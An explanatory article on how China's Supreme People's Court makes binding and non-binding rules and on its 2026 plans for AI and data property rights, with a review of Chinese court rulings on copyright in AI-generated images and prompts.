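# China's Supreme People's Court and its plan for judicial rules on AI and data property rights

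## How Chinese courts make rules, and what "data property rights" means

On 27 May 2026, Liu Guixiang, a senior member of the adjudication committee of China's Supreme People's Court (SPC), told a press conference in Beijing that Chinese courts would refine their rules on artificial intelligence and data property rights between 2026 and 2030, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026). The SPC, China's highest court, decides cases and also writes general rules for lower courts, which it can do without waiting for a suitable case. How strictly a rule binds judges depends on the type of document the SPC uses to issue it.

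### Four levels of court and three internet courts

China has about 3,500 courts on four levels. Basic people's courts, in counties and city districts, hear most disputes first. The intermediate courts are above them, followed by a high court for each province and then the SPC. A party that loses can appeal once, to the next court up, and the appeal judgment is final unless a court agrees to reopen the case. Most disputes therefore end at least two levels below the SPC. In 2025 courts across the country accepted 37.486 million trial and enforcement matters, of which the SPC accepted 29,154, or about one in 1,300 (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*). The SPC can't keep thousands of courts consistent by correcting so small a share of their work, which is one reason it issues so much written guidance.

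The three internet courts, in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou, belong to the lowest level, and several of the early AI disputes began there. Since 1 November 2025 their jurisdiction has included disputes over who owns network data, infringements and contracts concerning such data, and online cases about personal information, virtual property and unfair competition. The rules, translated by China IP Law Update in *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright Cases* (2025), cover only cases from the court's own city that a basic court would otherwise have heard, so a data dispute in Shanghai still starts in an ordinary court. China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025) overstates this jurisdiction when it says that internet courts handle all such disputes. Appeals from the internet courts go to the local intermediate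 court or, for some subjects, to a specialised one.

The same rules took online copyright cases away from the internet courts. The Beijing Internet Court was already known for its rulings on AI-made pictures, and Aaron Wininger, the lawyer who writes China IP Law Update, wondered whether the SPC now considered that area of law settled. Apparently it did not, since Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that in September 2026 the SPC left open whether AI output can have copyright.

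### The SPC's tools, from strongest to weakest

A judicial interpretation is the strongest kind of rule the SPC makes. In 1981 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature, gave the SPC power to interpret how courts should apply statutes. An interpretation may be a long set of articles with no link to any one case. The adjudication committee, on which Liu sits, must approve it, and the SPC must file it with the Standing Committee within 30 days, according to *司法解释性质文件备案审查的困局与出路* (Nie Youlun, 2025), an article on how the legislature supervises the court's texts. Interpretations have legal effect. A judge who bases a decision on one must cite it in the judgment, after the statute, according to China Justice Observer's summary of the SPC's rules. The legal scholar Susan Finder, in her blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2021), attributes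 the practice to Chinese legislation being slow to arrive and abstract. Lower courts must apply interpretations, but Finder adds that nobody is quite sure how far they bind institutions outside the courts.

Judicial policy documents, usually titled "Opinions", rank below interpretations. They are not legally binding, so a judge may cite one in the reasoning but may not base the decision on it. Judges mostly follow them anyway, because the SPC supervises the lower courts and a ruling that departs from its known view may be overturned on appeal.

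Nie's example is drink-driving. In 2013 the SPC, the national prosecutors' office and the police ministry issued a strict document on how to handle it. Courts closed just over 90,000 dangerous-driving cases that year, 9.5% of all criminal cases. In 2019 they closed 319,000, or 24.6%. A milder document followed in 2023, and in the first half of 2024 new cases fell by almost 13%. More cars and more roadside checks probably explain part of the rise, but the fall is hard to explain without the change of document.

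Opinions are also quicker to write than interpretations. Finder writes in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) that the SPC chose the form for its September 2026 Opinions on AI disputes because interpretations are meant to stand for a long time and are often slow to draft. Opinions used to receive less supervision, since the SPC did not file policy documents with the legislature. That seems to be changing, as Zhu finds a new emphasis in the SPC's 2026 work report on bringing policy documents into the legislature's system of recording and review.

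The SPC can also take a final judgment from any court in the country and publish it as a guiding case, under rules issued in 2010. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Case Guidance (2010)* reserves that label to the SPC. Courts hearing similar disputes must consult the guiding case and follow its main points. If a party cites one, the judge is supposed to state whether the court followed it and why. Guiding cases are much weaker than precedent in England or the United States. Judges often ignore the ones that parties cite, and appeal courts do not seem to overturn a judgment for that alone.

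Reference cases are more numerous than guiding cases and rank a step below them. The SPC vets each one before it enters the People's Court Case Database, which also holds the guiding cases, as Zhou, Si and colleagues (2024) describe in *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读*. *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures*, by the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, translates the main rules for using the database. Since May 2024, judges have had to search the database when they hear a case, refer to similar cases in it, and respond in the judgment when a party relies on one. They may use a reference case's reasoning but may not cite the case as the basis for judgment. Judges have some incentive to comply because courts consider this duty when they evaluate the quality of their work. The SPC generally admits no more than two cases on a specific point of law, so a single case can have considerable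 influence in a field as new as AI.

The last source of guidance is the Court Answers Platform, an internal website that the SPC opened in July 2023. A judge who is stuck on a point of law writes up the question, gets a superior's approval and sends it to the next higher court, where another judge drafts a reply and senior colleagues check it. The replies are not binding, but judges use the service heavily. By late August 2024 they had sent in over 650,000 questions and received more than 550,000 answers, according to *Supreme People's Court's New Court Answers Platform* (Finder and Zeng, 2024). The SPC publishes a small selection of the replies, which practising lawyers read as forecasts of how courts will rule. Many top law firms sent out alerts after it published one on investors' rights to make shareholders buy back the investors' shares.

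Finder and Zeng are uneasy about the unpublished answers. Judges are supposed to ask abstract legal questions, but many questions are based on the facts of a pending case, and the judge who replies has heard no argument from either side. The parties may never learn of the exchange.

These channels also carry material up to the SPC. Supreme People's Court Monitor reports that an interpretation of 30 December 2025 drew on questions from the platform. The drafters of the September 2026 Opinions went through both the platform and the case database. MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reports that Li Jian, who heads the SPC's intellectual property division, described the same route for AI in March 2026. He said the court would publish representative cases, distil rules from individual rulings, and use those rules to guide the lower courts.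 A district court's judgment about one picture or one chatbot can contribute to a national rule, even though it binds no other court.

### Old statutes for a new subject

China has no dedicated AI law, so the SPC's guidance carries more weight on AI than it would in a field with its own statute. At the 27 May press conference, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, said that the government would speed up its legislative work on AI. China does have administrative rules under which companies file their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and label AI output. As Zhao points out, these rules mostly concern how companies develop and use AI. They are less help to a judge deciding whether one party owes another money.

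Judges turn to four general statutes for that. The Civil Code covers contracts and a person's rights in their name, likeness, voice and reputation. Its ordinary liability rule, Article 1165, makes people liable for harm they cause through their own fault. The Copyright Law protects original works, so it bears on both the pictures a model generates and the books and drawings developers feed into it. The Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to have consent or another legal ground before it handles information about identifiable people. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids businesses to compete dishonestly, and courts have mainly used it to protect commercial data that copyright and trade secret law do not cover.

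Broad wording leaves room for judges to disagree. Judges who applied the same originality requirement to AI output have already reached opposite results, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Information Technology 2026*.

### Property in data

With data, it is unclear even what kind of right a court should protect. For example, a delivery firm's couriers might carry phones that record where each trip started and ended, which streets it followed, and how long the courier stopped at each junction. After a few years, the firm would have a detailed picture of how traffic moves through a city. A navigation company would pay for it, and a retailer looking for a warehouse site might too.

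Plain ownership fits these records badly. Unlike a thief who takes a van, a rival who copies the route records deprives the firm only of its lead. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that led the drafting of China's data policy, told the Xinhua reporter Pan Jie (2022) that data in general strain traditional rules of property because they are intangible, use does not consume them, and anyone can copy them without limit at almost no cost. Several parties also contributed to the records. The couriers made the trips, the customers gave the addresses, and the firm paid for the app and the servers. Making any one of them the owner would let that party block everyone else's use.

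The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the December 2022 policy as the *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* on the basic institutions for data. Chinese lawyers call it the "Data Twenty". Despite its title, it is unrelated to the SPC's own Opinions. The policy avoids naming an owner of data. Instead of exclusive ownership, it provides for separate rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products, in the wording of China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026).

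The data regulator, the National Data Administration, has since defined the three rights in its trial guidelines on registration, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026). The right to hold data lets a firm keep data that it obtained lawfully, or have someone else keep them. The delivery firm can store its records itself or pay a cloud company to do so. The right to use data covers processing, aggregating and analysing them, whether to run a business better or to derive new data. The firm can use its records to plan shorter rounds, or to compile a table of average speeds by street and hour. The right to operate data is the right to supply them to others, by transfer or licence, as a contribution to a company's capital, or as security for a loan.

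The firm can grant these rights separately. It might let the navigation company use the records to forecast traffic, forbid it to pass them on, and keep the files on its own servers. The firm would still have to respect the couriers' rights, because a log of where a particular person went is personal information no matter who holds it.

If the rival does copy the records, the firm cannot sue on the basis of the Data Twenty alone, because a judge must base a judgment on legislation or a judicial interpretation, and a policy paper is neither. Article 127 of the Civil Code mentions data, but the civil law scholar Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, calls it declaratory because it states that data interests deserve protection without defining them. Wang found no other national law or regulation that defined them.

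Ning Yuan (2023), in *从数据生产到数据流通*, also reads the Data Twenty modestly. On this reading, its drafters separated the rights to get data moving, without allocating them in law, and left open who controls data before the rights are divided. Ning would give control to whoever produced the data, and distinguishes producing data from doing the digital labour behind them. For the route records, that seems to favour the firm over its couriers. Wang would recognise both prior rights for the people the data come from and property rights for the business that processes them, so both would have a claim. Neither proposal is law. Shen (2023), in *Data Property Rights*, wrote of the need to turn "rights on paper" into legal ones, and Shi Jianzhong (2025), in *数据分层确权的法理构造*, still blamed vague property rules for a market in which data are plentiful but hard to trade.

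A registration certificate gives the firm limited help. China IPR reports that in suits under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, courts treat certificates from the parallel register of data intellectual property as preliminary evidence, which the other side can rebut.

The firm would therefore most likely sue for unfair competition. It would argue that it built up the records lawfully and at its own expense, and that the rival took them in a way no honest business would. If it wins, it will have a judgment against that rival but not a property right it can enforce against everyone, as the owner of a building has, and a buyer or a bank will notice the difference. In December 2025 the SPC added headings for data to its list of causes of action, the categories under which courts register civil cases, as the Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2025) reported. The firm's lawyer can now file the claim under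 a heading that fits. Judges still have to work out what the firm must prove, and they have had little practice. By Zhu's figures, Chinese courts decided 908 disputes over data ownership and data transactions in 2025.

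## What the court announced in 2026

On 27 May 2026, the State Council Information Office, which runs press conferences for China's central government, held one on "law-based governance" in general, so AI was one subject among many. Liu Guixiang spoke for the SPC and Wu Zeng for the Ministry of Justice. Xinhua also quotes Teng Jiguo, from the Communist Party commission that oversees the courts, prosecutors and police.

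Liu said that the courts would step up research and write new judicial guidelines for emerging industries during the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's national development plan for 2026-2030. The guidelines would focus on new kinds of business in the digital economy. Liu named data rights, data transactions and AI-generated content among the areas where the courts meant to improve their standards.

Data rights determine whether the delivery firm can stop a rival from copying its route records. A dispute over a data transaction would arise if the navigation company bought the records and then found that half the city was missing, or that the firm had never been entitled to sell them. AI-generated content is text, pictures, sound or video that a model produces, usually from a user's prompt. People may go to court over who owns it, or who pays when it copies someone's work or damages someone's reputation.

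Liu's reasons for all this were economic. Better rules were meant to bring digital technology closer to the "real economy" of factories, farms and shops, and to strengthen the basic institutions for data as a factor of production, a term that groups data with land, labour and capital. These aims place competing demands on a court. Buyers won't pay much for data that anyone else can copy freely, but if every holder can exclude everyone else, less data circulates, and the policy is meant to make it circulate.

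### How much Liu promised

Liu promised research, guidelines and better standards by the end of 2030. Xinhua mentions no earlier deadline or draft, and does not say whether the courts would recognise property rights in data or only continue to punish particular acts of copying.

Liu also left open what form the rules would take. The form matters because a judge can base a judgment on a judicial interpretation but not on a set of Opinions. State media use the English word "guidelines" loosely, so it does little to show which form is meant. A month earlier, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) had referred to a "judicial guideline", and the SPC eventually published Opinions.

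Liu was more definite about finance. The courts would move quickly to issue judicial interpretations, the strongest kind of rule the SPC makes, on compensation for insider trading and market manipulation, according to The Block's *China's top court to study judicial rules for crypto* (2026). On virtual currencies and cross-border finance, Liu offered only in-depth research into how courts should judge the cases. The pledge on data and AI is somewhere between these two in firmness, since Liu said there would be rules but not what kind.

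Cao (2026) had already reported both financial pledges in February. According to *Finance sector to get stronger legal shield*, the SPC planned the interpretations on insider trading and market manipulation and would study virtual-currency cases.

China bans cryptocurrency trading on the mainland, and a joint notice of February 2026 treats investments in cryptocurrencies as legally invalid, so investors bear their own losses. Yet The Block notes that several local courts had earlier treated bitcoin as virtual property in ownership disputes. Judges have to decide how far to protect something valuable that its holder is not allowed to trade. The government does want people to trade data, but the law has yet to define what the seller owns.

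Wu Zeng's remark may matter more than Liu's. Wu said that the government would accelerate "comprehensive legislative work" to support the healthy development of AI, along with legislation on the low-altitude economy, such as drone delivery. It is unclear from the English wording whether Wu meant one comprehensive AI law or work on many separate ones. The difference matters to the courts because a single AI statute would override much of what the SPC had written by then, since the SPC can only tell judges how to apply existing statutes.

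Wu gave no date. Teng spoke of a mechanism for legislating quickly on urgent problems but, in Xinhua's account, did not connect it with AI. China still had no such law on 7 September, when SPC vice-president Tao Kaiyuan presented the September 2026 Opinions at a press conference, according to the SPC's account.

### The plans behind the statement

Liu was passing on national policy as much as announcing the court's own ideas. Zhu explains in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* that the SPC works out what Party strategies require of the courts and carries out those requirements within existing law. The national policy on AI dates back at least to April 2025, when Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should hurry to write laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines.

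The 15th Five-Year Plan repeats that list and adds the more specific task of exploring rules on who holds the rights in AI-generated output and on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users. Tao quoted this task in September. "Operators" seems to mean companies that offer a model as a service.

The Chinese phrase for ownership refers to whom the rights belong. It seems to imply that somebody has rights in a picture made by a model, which Chinese judges have not agreed on, though the verb "explore" leaves room for a different answer. If a shopkeeper asks an online service for a poster and gets one with a copied drawing in it, three parties could be responsible: the company that trained the model, the company that runs the service, and the shopkeeper who typed the prompt and displayed the poster. The plan mentions all three kinds of party but does not divide responsibility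 among them.

The plan discusses data mainly in Part 4, on "Digital China". Chapter 12 covers the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and chapter 14 covers a healthy and orderly environment for digital development. Chapter 19 is about letting markets allocate factors of production, the category in which Liu placed data. Judging by these headings, the planners see data mainly as an input the economy needs more of.

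On 9 March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, delivered the court's annual work report to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Zhu notes that Xi and other Party leaders comment on a draft of the report, so its wording is deliberate. Zhang discussed AI under science and technology and said that courts should leave innovators some room for error. His example was a case in which a generative AI service made a mistake. The court in that case found no infringement because the developer had taken due care and the mistake had not actually harmed the claimant.

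Zhang discussed data separately, in a passage on the digital economy. Zhang said that courts used trade secret, copyright and unfair competition law to punish people who infringed others' interests in data, but did not propose a new property right.

The work plan for 2026 gave less detail than Liu would in May. Zhang said only that the courts would promote the orderly development of the digital economy and of "AI Plus", the government's programme for bringing AI into other industries. Zhu finds more specific information about coming rules on technology in the SPC's reform outline for 2024-2028, which it issued to the lower courts. For example, the outline said the SPC would amend the rules on internet courts, which it did in 2025.

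### The court's plan for intellectual property

The SPC also has its own plan for 2026-2030, confined to intellectual property. The court addressed the *人民法院知识产权司法保护实施方案（2026—2030年）* (2026), dated 17 April, to the high courts and released it on 20 April. The plan sets out general requirements, main tasks, reforms and working arrangements, with an emphasis on emerging fields. Such a plan directs the courts' work over several years, but a judge could not use it to decide a case.

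China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Implementation Plan for Judicial Protection* (2026) lists technologies for which the SPC wants stronger protection, including integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, basic software, biomanufacturing and aerospace. AI is not on the list, but the plan separately addresses the rules for judging AI cases.

The separation makes sense. If a rival copies a patented machine tool, the patent holder can rely on fairly settled law and mainly wants a quick hearing and adequate damages. A person who claims copyright in a picture made by a model must first persuade the court that the copyright exists. Because the plan is about intellectual property, it does not cover much of the litigation over AI, such as a claim by someone whom a chatbot falsely described as a criminal.

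Tao Kaiyuan and Li Jian spoke to the press on 20 April. Tao stressed the need to deal with disputes over AI-generated content and AI models. According to Cao's report, Li said the court was trying to balance the protection of data rights against development and use. Li's list of the people whose rights the courts should safeguard matches the three rights in the Data Twenty almost exactly, so the SPC seems to have adopted the policy's vocabulary.

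Officials also announced that the SPC was drafting guidance on AI disputes (Cao; MLex, *China's top court prepares AI dispute guidance amid training data, copyright issues*, 2026).

Liu's statement of 27 May therefore described work on AI that was already under way, and the September 2026 Opinions followed a little over three months later. The promise on data property rights looks newer, because the draft that Cao and MLex describe was about AI disputes and neither mentions a separate text on data property rights.

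The State Council's intellectual property plan for 2026-2030 is dated 27 July, two months after the briefing, so it came too late to guide Liu. It was published in abridged form. In the passage Tao quoted in September, the State Council undertakes to improve the intellectual property rules for algorithms, AI-generated output and the platform economy. "Improve" sounds firmer than the Five-Year Plan's "explore", but the passage does not settle who should own AI output, or whether anyone should.

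Other bodies may address some of these questions before the SPC does. Under the *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), the national work plan for intellectual property, the Party's propaganda department and the Ministry of Justice are to speed up revisions to the regulations implementing the Copyright Law and the regulations on distributing works online. The entries for these revisions do not mention AI, but if the new regulations covered it, courts would have specific legislation to apply where they now rely on general statutes.

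### The 908 data disputes

Zhang Jun told the National People's Congress in March that courts concluded 908 data disputes in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before. That implies about 723 in 2024.

Chinese courts closed 22.3 million civil and commercial cases in 2025, according to figures attached to the work report, and roughly one in 25,000 was a data dispute. Even if no court closed more than one data dispute, about 2,600 of the country's 3,500 courts closed none. A judge who gets such a case will often have no colleague who has handled one, which is a decent argument for written rules. The sums can still be large. A Jiangsu court awarded 30 million yuan, including punitive damages, in a case where the defendant had used a stolen collection of data to develop a product.

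It is unclear exactly which cases the SPC counted. The Chinese description of the category, disputes over data ownership and transactions, ends with 等 ("and so on"), and the notes to the report explain how the SPC counts cases in general but do not define a data dispute. The SPC introduced its own headings for data only in December 2025, so courts must have registered most of these cases under other headings, such as unfair competition or breach of contract, and someone must have sorted them by subject. Some of the 25.6% rise could come from more thorough sorting. Tao cited the same 908 cases in April when discussing intellectual property in emerging sectors, according to Cao, which suggests that the SPC regards data disputes largely as a branch of intellectual property.

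Zhang counted personal information disputes separately. Courts concluded 915 of them, up 65%, so they slightly outnumbered the data disputes and were growing faster. The line between the two groups can't be very sharp. If a courier sued over the sale of a log of their movements, the case would concern both a data transaction and personal information.

Zhang gave no figure for AI disputes. Courts probably count a case about an AI-generated picture among the 496,000 intellectual property cases they closed in 2025, and a case about a cloned voice among personality rights cases. The figure of 908 therefore covers only the data half of what Liu promised to work on, and doesn't show how common AI disputes are.

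The 908 data disputes may also exclude early settlements. In 2025 courts began to register disputes before sending them to mediation, and the SPC leaves those that mediators settle at that stage out of its national total of trial and enforcement cases. It may have counted data disputes the same way. If so, the omission could be sizeable for data transactions, because companies that still want to do business with each other have good reason to settle early.

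## Who owns a picture made with AI: Li v. Liu and the rulings that differ

Liu promised better standards for AI-generated content two and a half years after a Chinese court first ruled on who owns a picture made with AI. In a typical dispute, someone types a description into an image generator and posts the result, a stranger reuses it, and a court must decide whether the first person had any rights in it. Copyright would let that person stop others from copying the picture or putting it online. It protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may paint a girl at sunset but needs permission to copy someone else's painting of one.

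### A portrait at dusk

The Beijing Internet Court issued the first ruling on a picture made with AI, *Li v. Liu*, on 27 November 2023. The plaintiff, Li, had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run. Li wanted a photorealistic close-up of a young woman at dusk.

Li first installed two models that other people had shared online, one for realistic Asian faces and a smaller add-on for women in traditional Chinese dress. Li then entered about two dozen phrases describing the desired picture, including the colour of the woman's plaits, the low sun and the grain of old film. A much longer list of negative prompts covered what the model should leave out, such as cartoons, bad hands and missing fingers. Li wrote only the first few negative prompts and copied the rest from an online forum.

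Li also chose the settings. One controls how closely the model follows the prompts. Another, the seed, is a number that fixes the random pattern the model starts from, so the same seed, prompts and settings should give the same picture again.

After seeing the first picture, Li made three changes, each of which produced a new picture. Li adjusted the influence of the add-on, lowered the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and added words to the prompt, including "shy" and "cool pose". The lawsuit concerned the fourth picture.

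Li posted the picture on 26 February 2023 on Xiaohongshu, a social media platform, under the title "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze", and tagged it as an AI illustration. Four days later, Ms Liu used it to illustrate a love poem on an account with 46,000 followers. Xiaohongshu stamps downloaded pictures with a watermark that includes the poster's user number, but Ms Liu's copy had none. Li asked for a public apology and 5,000 yuan.

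Ms Liu replied that she had found the picture through an online search but no longer knew where, and that her readers came for the poem. She also argued that such pictures were nearly worthless. One of her screenshots showed a seller offering more than 12,000 AI pictures of beautiful women for 9.9 yuan.

### How the court got to "author"

China's Copyright Law defines a work as an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that can be expressed in a certain form. The court split this definition into four requirements and found in one sentence that the picture met two of them. It looked like any photograph or painting, so it belonged to art and had a form.

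The court required an intellectual achievement to involve human mental effort. It found this effort in the whole process from Li's first conception to the final choice, which included designing the figure, choosing and ordering the prompts, and deciding which result matched the plan. The judges also considered that Stable Diffusion had not fetched an existing picture, as a search engine would, or rearranged parts that its programmers had prepared.

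To be original, a work must come from the author independently and show something personal, which rules out "mechanical" results that anyone following the same procedure would get. The court conceded that the model had "drawn" nearly all the lines and colours. But Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and had kept adjusting the picture. At the hearing, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got a different picture each time. The judges concluded that different people would make different pictures with the model, so the portrait was not a mechanical result.

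The demonstration may not prove much, because it showed only that Li's inputs changed the picture, not that Li decided how it would change. One of the three changes lowered the seed by one, and nobody can foresee what that will do to a face or a pose. The user can only look at the new picture and keep or reject it. Photographers make a similar choice when they go through a day's shots, but here the model generated the options.

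The court found that the model could not be the author, because the Copyright Law recognises only people and organisations as authors. The model's designers had put their effort into making a tool and had no part in creating this picture, and their licence disclaimed any rights in the output. The court therefore concluded that the author was Li, who had set up the model and selected the result.

The judges themselves raised a difficult comparison with commissioned portraits. A client may give detailed instructions, but the law normally treats the painter as the author. The court reasoned that a painter has a will and adds their own choices, while a model has no will, so Li was a person using a tool. This reasoning chooses between Li and the model as the author but does not address the possibility that the picture has none. The United States Copyright Office is close to the view that it has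 none. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the Office's position, prompts alone do not give the user copyright in the output.

The court therefore found that Ms Liu had infringed Li's right to put the work online and his right to be named as its author. Xiaohongshu had assigned the number in the watermark, but it could be traced to Li, who was content to treat it as a signature. The court presumed that Ms Liu had removed the watermark because she could not say where her copy came from. It ordered her to post an apology for at least 24 hours and pay 500 yuan, the statutory minimum when nobody can work out the loss, the profit or a fair licence fee.

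Neither side appealed, according to the court's September 2025 summary, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. The news site Huanqiu reports that Li gave up the 500 yuan in January 2024 and said the court's standard mattered more than the result.

### Half a heart and three chairs

A second court reached the same result on 18 October 2024. Lin, a designer, had used the image generator Midjourney to make a night scene in which half a red heart floats on a river and its reflection completes the shape. Lin changed the keywords dozens of times to adjust the heart's size, light and shape, edited the picture by hand in Photoshop, and put it back into the generator for further rounds, according to Huanqiu's *AI生成作品究竟有没有著作权?*. An inflatables company and a property developer then used very similar pictures in their publicity.

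China IP Law Update's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* describes how the judges in Changshu, Jiangsu province, logged into Lin's Midjourney account in court and went through the successive prompts and pictures. They also checked that Midjourney's terms gave users the rights in their output. They held that Lin had copyright in the picture and that the promotional copy infringed it.

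Lin lost on the real half-heart balloon that the inflatables company had also built and floated on a lake. LexBlog reports that this did not infringe because a half-heart balloon is an idea, and copyright in one picture of it does not extend to the idea.

The first refusal came from a court in Zhangjiagang, another city in Jiangsu, on 19 March 2025. China Law Insight calls the case Feng v. Dongshan Company. Feng had used Midjourney to make three pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies, in pink, blue and orange. The prompt was a single line describing a jelly texture, a cute butterfly shape and a light background. Feng posted the pictures and prompts on Xiaohongshu, hoping to interest furniture makers.

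One of the defendants contacted Feng, but the negotiations failed. The defendants then generated similar designs from Feng's published prompts, modified them over several rounds and sold the chairs. Feng asked the court to order the stock destroyed and award 200,000 yuan, but the court granted neither request.

The Zhangjiagang judges accepted that a person can have copyright in a picture made with AI, but they required records of the process that showed the user's distinctive choices and changes, such as refined prompts or adjusted settings. Feng could not provide enough of these records. When Feng entered almost the same prompts again, Midjourney produced visibly different chairs, and Feng acknowledged that the results were partly random. The court took this as a sign that the chairs' appearance had come mainly from Midjourney. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also held that prompts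 merely represent abstract ideas.

Feng might have lost even with copyright in the pictures. The defendants sold chairs, and under the Changshu court's reasoning about the balloon, a butterfly-shaped chair could easily count as an idea that anyone may use.

Technology's Legal Edge writes that Feng appealed to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost, but Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that neither side appealed. The difference matters because Changshu and Zhangjiagang both come under Suzhou, so an appeal ruling there would carry weight with both courts, including the one that had sided with Lin.

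### Showing the work

Later in 2025, the Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim over an AI-generated picture. Zhou, a content creator, claimed to have used an image generator to make a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant during a business partnership with a Beijing technology company. Zhou shared the picture in a group chat, and the company used it in promotions in October 2023 and March 2024. Zhou sued for damages and an apology. The company argued that both sides had worked on the prompts and that Zhou could not show any creative process.

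Zhou had no records from the time and offered the court a re-creation instead. The judges rejected it, and an appeal court agreed. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, a report on the court's announcement of 16 September 2025, Zhou had used a function that describes an existing picture in words. The words came from the finished pendant, so they were not the original prompts. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* adds that the re-creation was not consistent or comparable enough with the original process.

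Li had also re-created a picture for the court later, in a video. The difference is that Li still had the prompts, settings and seed, and could reproduce the portrait with them. Someone who worked just as hard with a tool that didn't save these details would struggle to prove their effort.

Judge Wang Yanjie explained that whoever claims an AI picture is original must prove it, as with any other work. But generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts have to look more closely at what the person contributed. Wang suggested that creators keep their prompts, sketches, successive versions and notes on what they selected. Few people who make a picture for fun will do this, so in practice the requirement to prove originality favours professionals.

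### Can anyone own a prompt?

Feng's rivals had worked from the published prompts, and a Shanghai company sued to stop that kind of reuse. In August 2022 it had entered six sets of prompts into Midjourney, asking for jellyfish, butterflies, a gem tree, a mushroom and a carp, drawn on papyrus in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. It later found almost identical pictures in works published by two people, Sheng and Zhu. The company claimed copyright in the prompts as literary works and asked for 9,000 yuan, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*.

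*Copyright in AI Prompts* (Sookman, 2026) translates much of the argument. The company compared its prompts to a film script, which guides other people's work but has its own copyright. It pointed to its choices, such as naming each creature after a gemstone and pairing papyrus with an artist best known for drawing women. The defendants answered that the phrases were stock terms in no meaningful order, and that choosing among them took taste rather than creativity. They also said that prompts only instruct a machine to carry out an idea.

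The Huangpu District court in Shanghai dismissed the claim on 6 November 2025. It found that the prompts listed conventional styles and materials without grammar, narrative or anything personal to the author, and that they were ideas rather than expression. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) notes that the company also failed to prove that the defendants controlled the Midjourney account that used the same prompts. The claim would therefore have failed even if the prompts had been protected.

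The court said that human input must be "creative, not merely laborious", and that a prompt of any length could qualify for copyright if it had a purposeful design and a distinctive aesthetic. Judge Hu Guyue told Huanqiu that protecting simple combinations of keywords could restrict the free use of language and hold back innovation. That seems right for these six prompts, because if someone could own a few words naming an artist, a butterfly and a type of paper, other users would have trouble asking for a similar picture.

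### Law or evidence?

Technology's Legal Edge argues that the courts agree on the law and that the picture cases had different outcomes because their facts differed. Li and Lin revised their pictures, while Feng claimed copyright in the first output. This argument is mostly right, since every court asked whether a person had contributed enough original intellectual input. The Zhangjiagang court's examples of such input, refining prompts and adjusting settings, closely match what Li did, so Li would probably have won there too.

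It is harder to say whether Feng would have lost in Beijing in 2023. The judges in Li v. Liu relied on both the user's design of the picture, through prompts and settings, and his later adjustments, and did not say whether the design alone would have been enough. They also did not hold it against him that the model had drawn the lines, whereas the Zhangjiagang judges counted the model's unpredictability against the user.

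The courts also seem to disagree about whether a prompt conveys only an idea. If it does, a longer series of prompts may convey only a more detailed idea, and the user's expression has to come from somewhere else, such as Lin's work in Photoshop. The Beijing judges treated prompts as a means of designing the picture itself. The Huangpu ruling may offer a way to reconcile the two views, since under it a sufficiently distinctive prompt can be expression. But no court has yet had to choose between them in a case with good records and no editing by hand.

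Suppose Chen asks an image generator for "a fox reading a newspaper on a night train, watercolour" and posts the first result. Wu starts with the same prompt but makes fifty revisions, including moving the fox to the window, replacing the newspaper with a map and dimming the lamp, and saves every version. A café then prints both pictures on its menus without asking either of them.

Chen would almost certainly lose in Zhangjiagang. Chen's prompt is about as detailed as Feng's, and entering it again would produce a different fox. Wu would probably win, because Wu has the records and the changes the court asked for.

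Under Li v. Liu, Wu's case is even stronger, because Li made only three changes after the first picture. Chen could argue that a fox with a newspaper on a night train is an unusual choice of subject. But the Beijing judges gave more credit to clear and specific descriptions of the elements and layout, and Chen left the layout to the model. Chen would probably lose in Beijing too, especially after the pendant ruling, but would have a better argument there than in Zhangjiagang.

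A court would not decide the case by the number of attempts. If Wu had entered the same words fifty times and kept the prettiest fox, the records would show patience and some taste, but a court might well find that too little for copyright. If Wu had deleted the records, the claim could fail as Zhou's did. If the café had hired a painter to make its own picture of a fox on a train, neither Chen nor Wu could object, because copyright does not protect the idea.

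### Should such pictures have copyright at all?

When the SPC issued its Opinions on AI disputes in September 2026, members of its research office published a commentary on them. An (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, reports that, according to the drafters, a work must be created by a human, be original, and have some form of expression. A picture on a screen clearly has a form of expression. The SPC set no rule on whether AI output can meet all three requirements because the drafters found opinion too divided.

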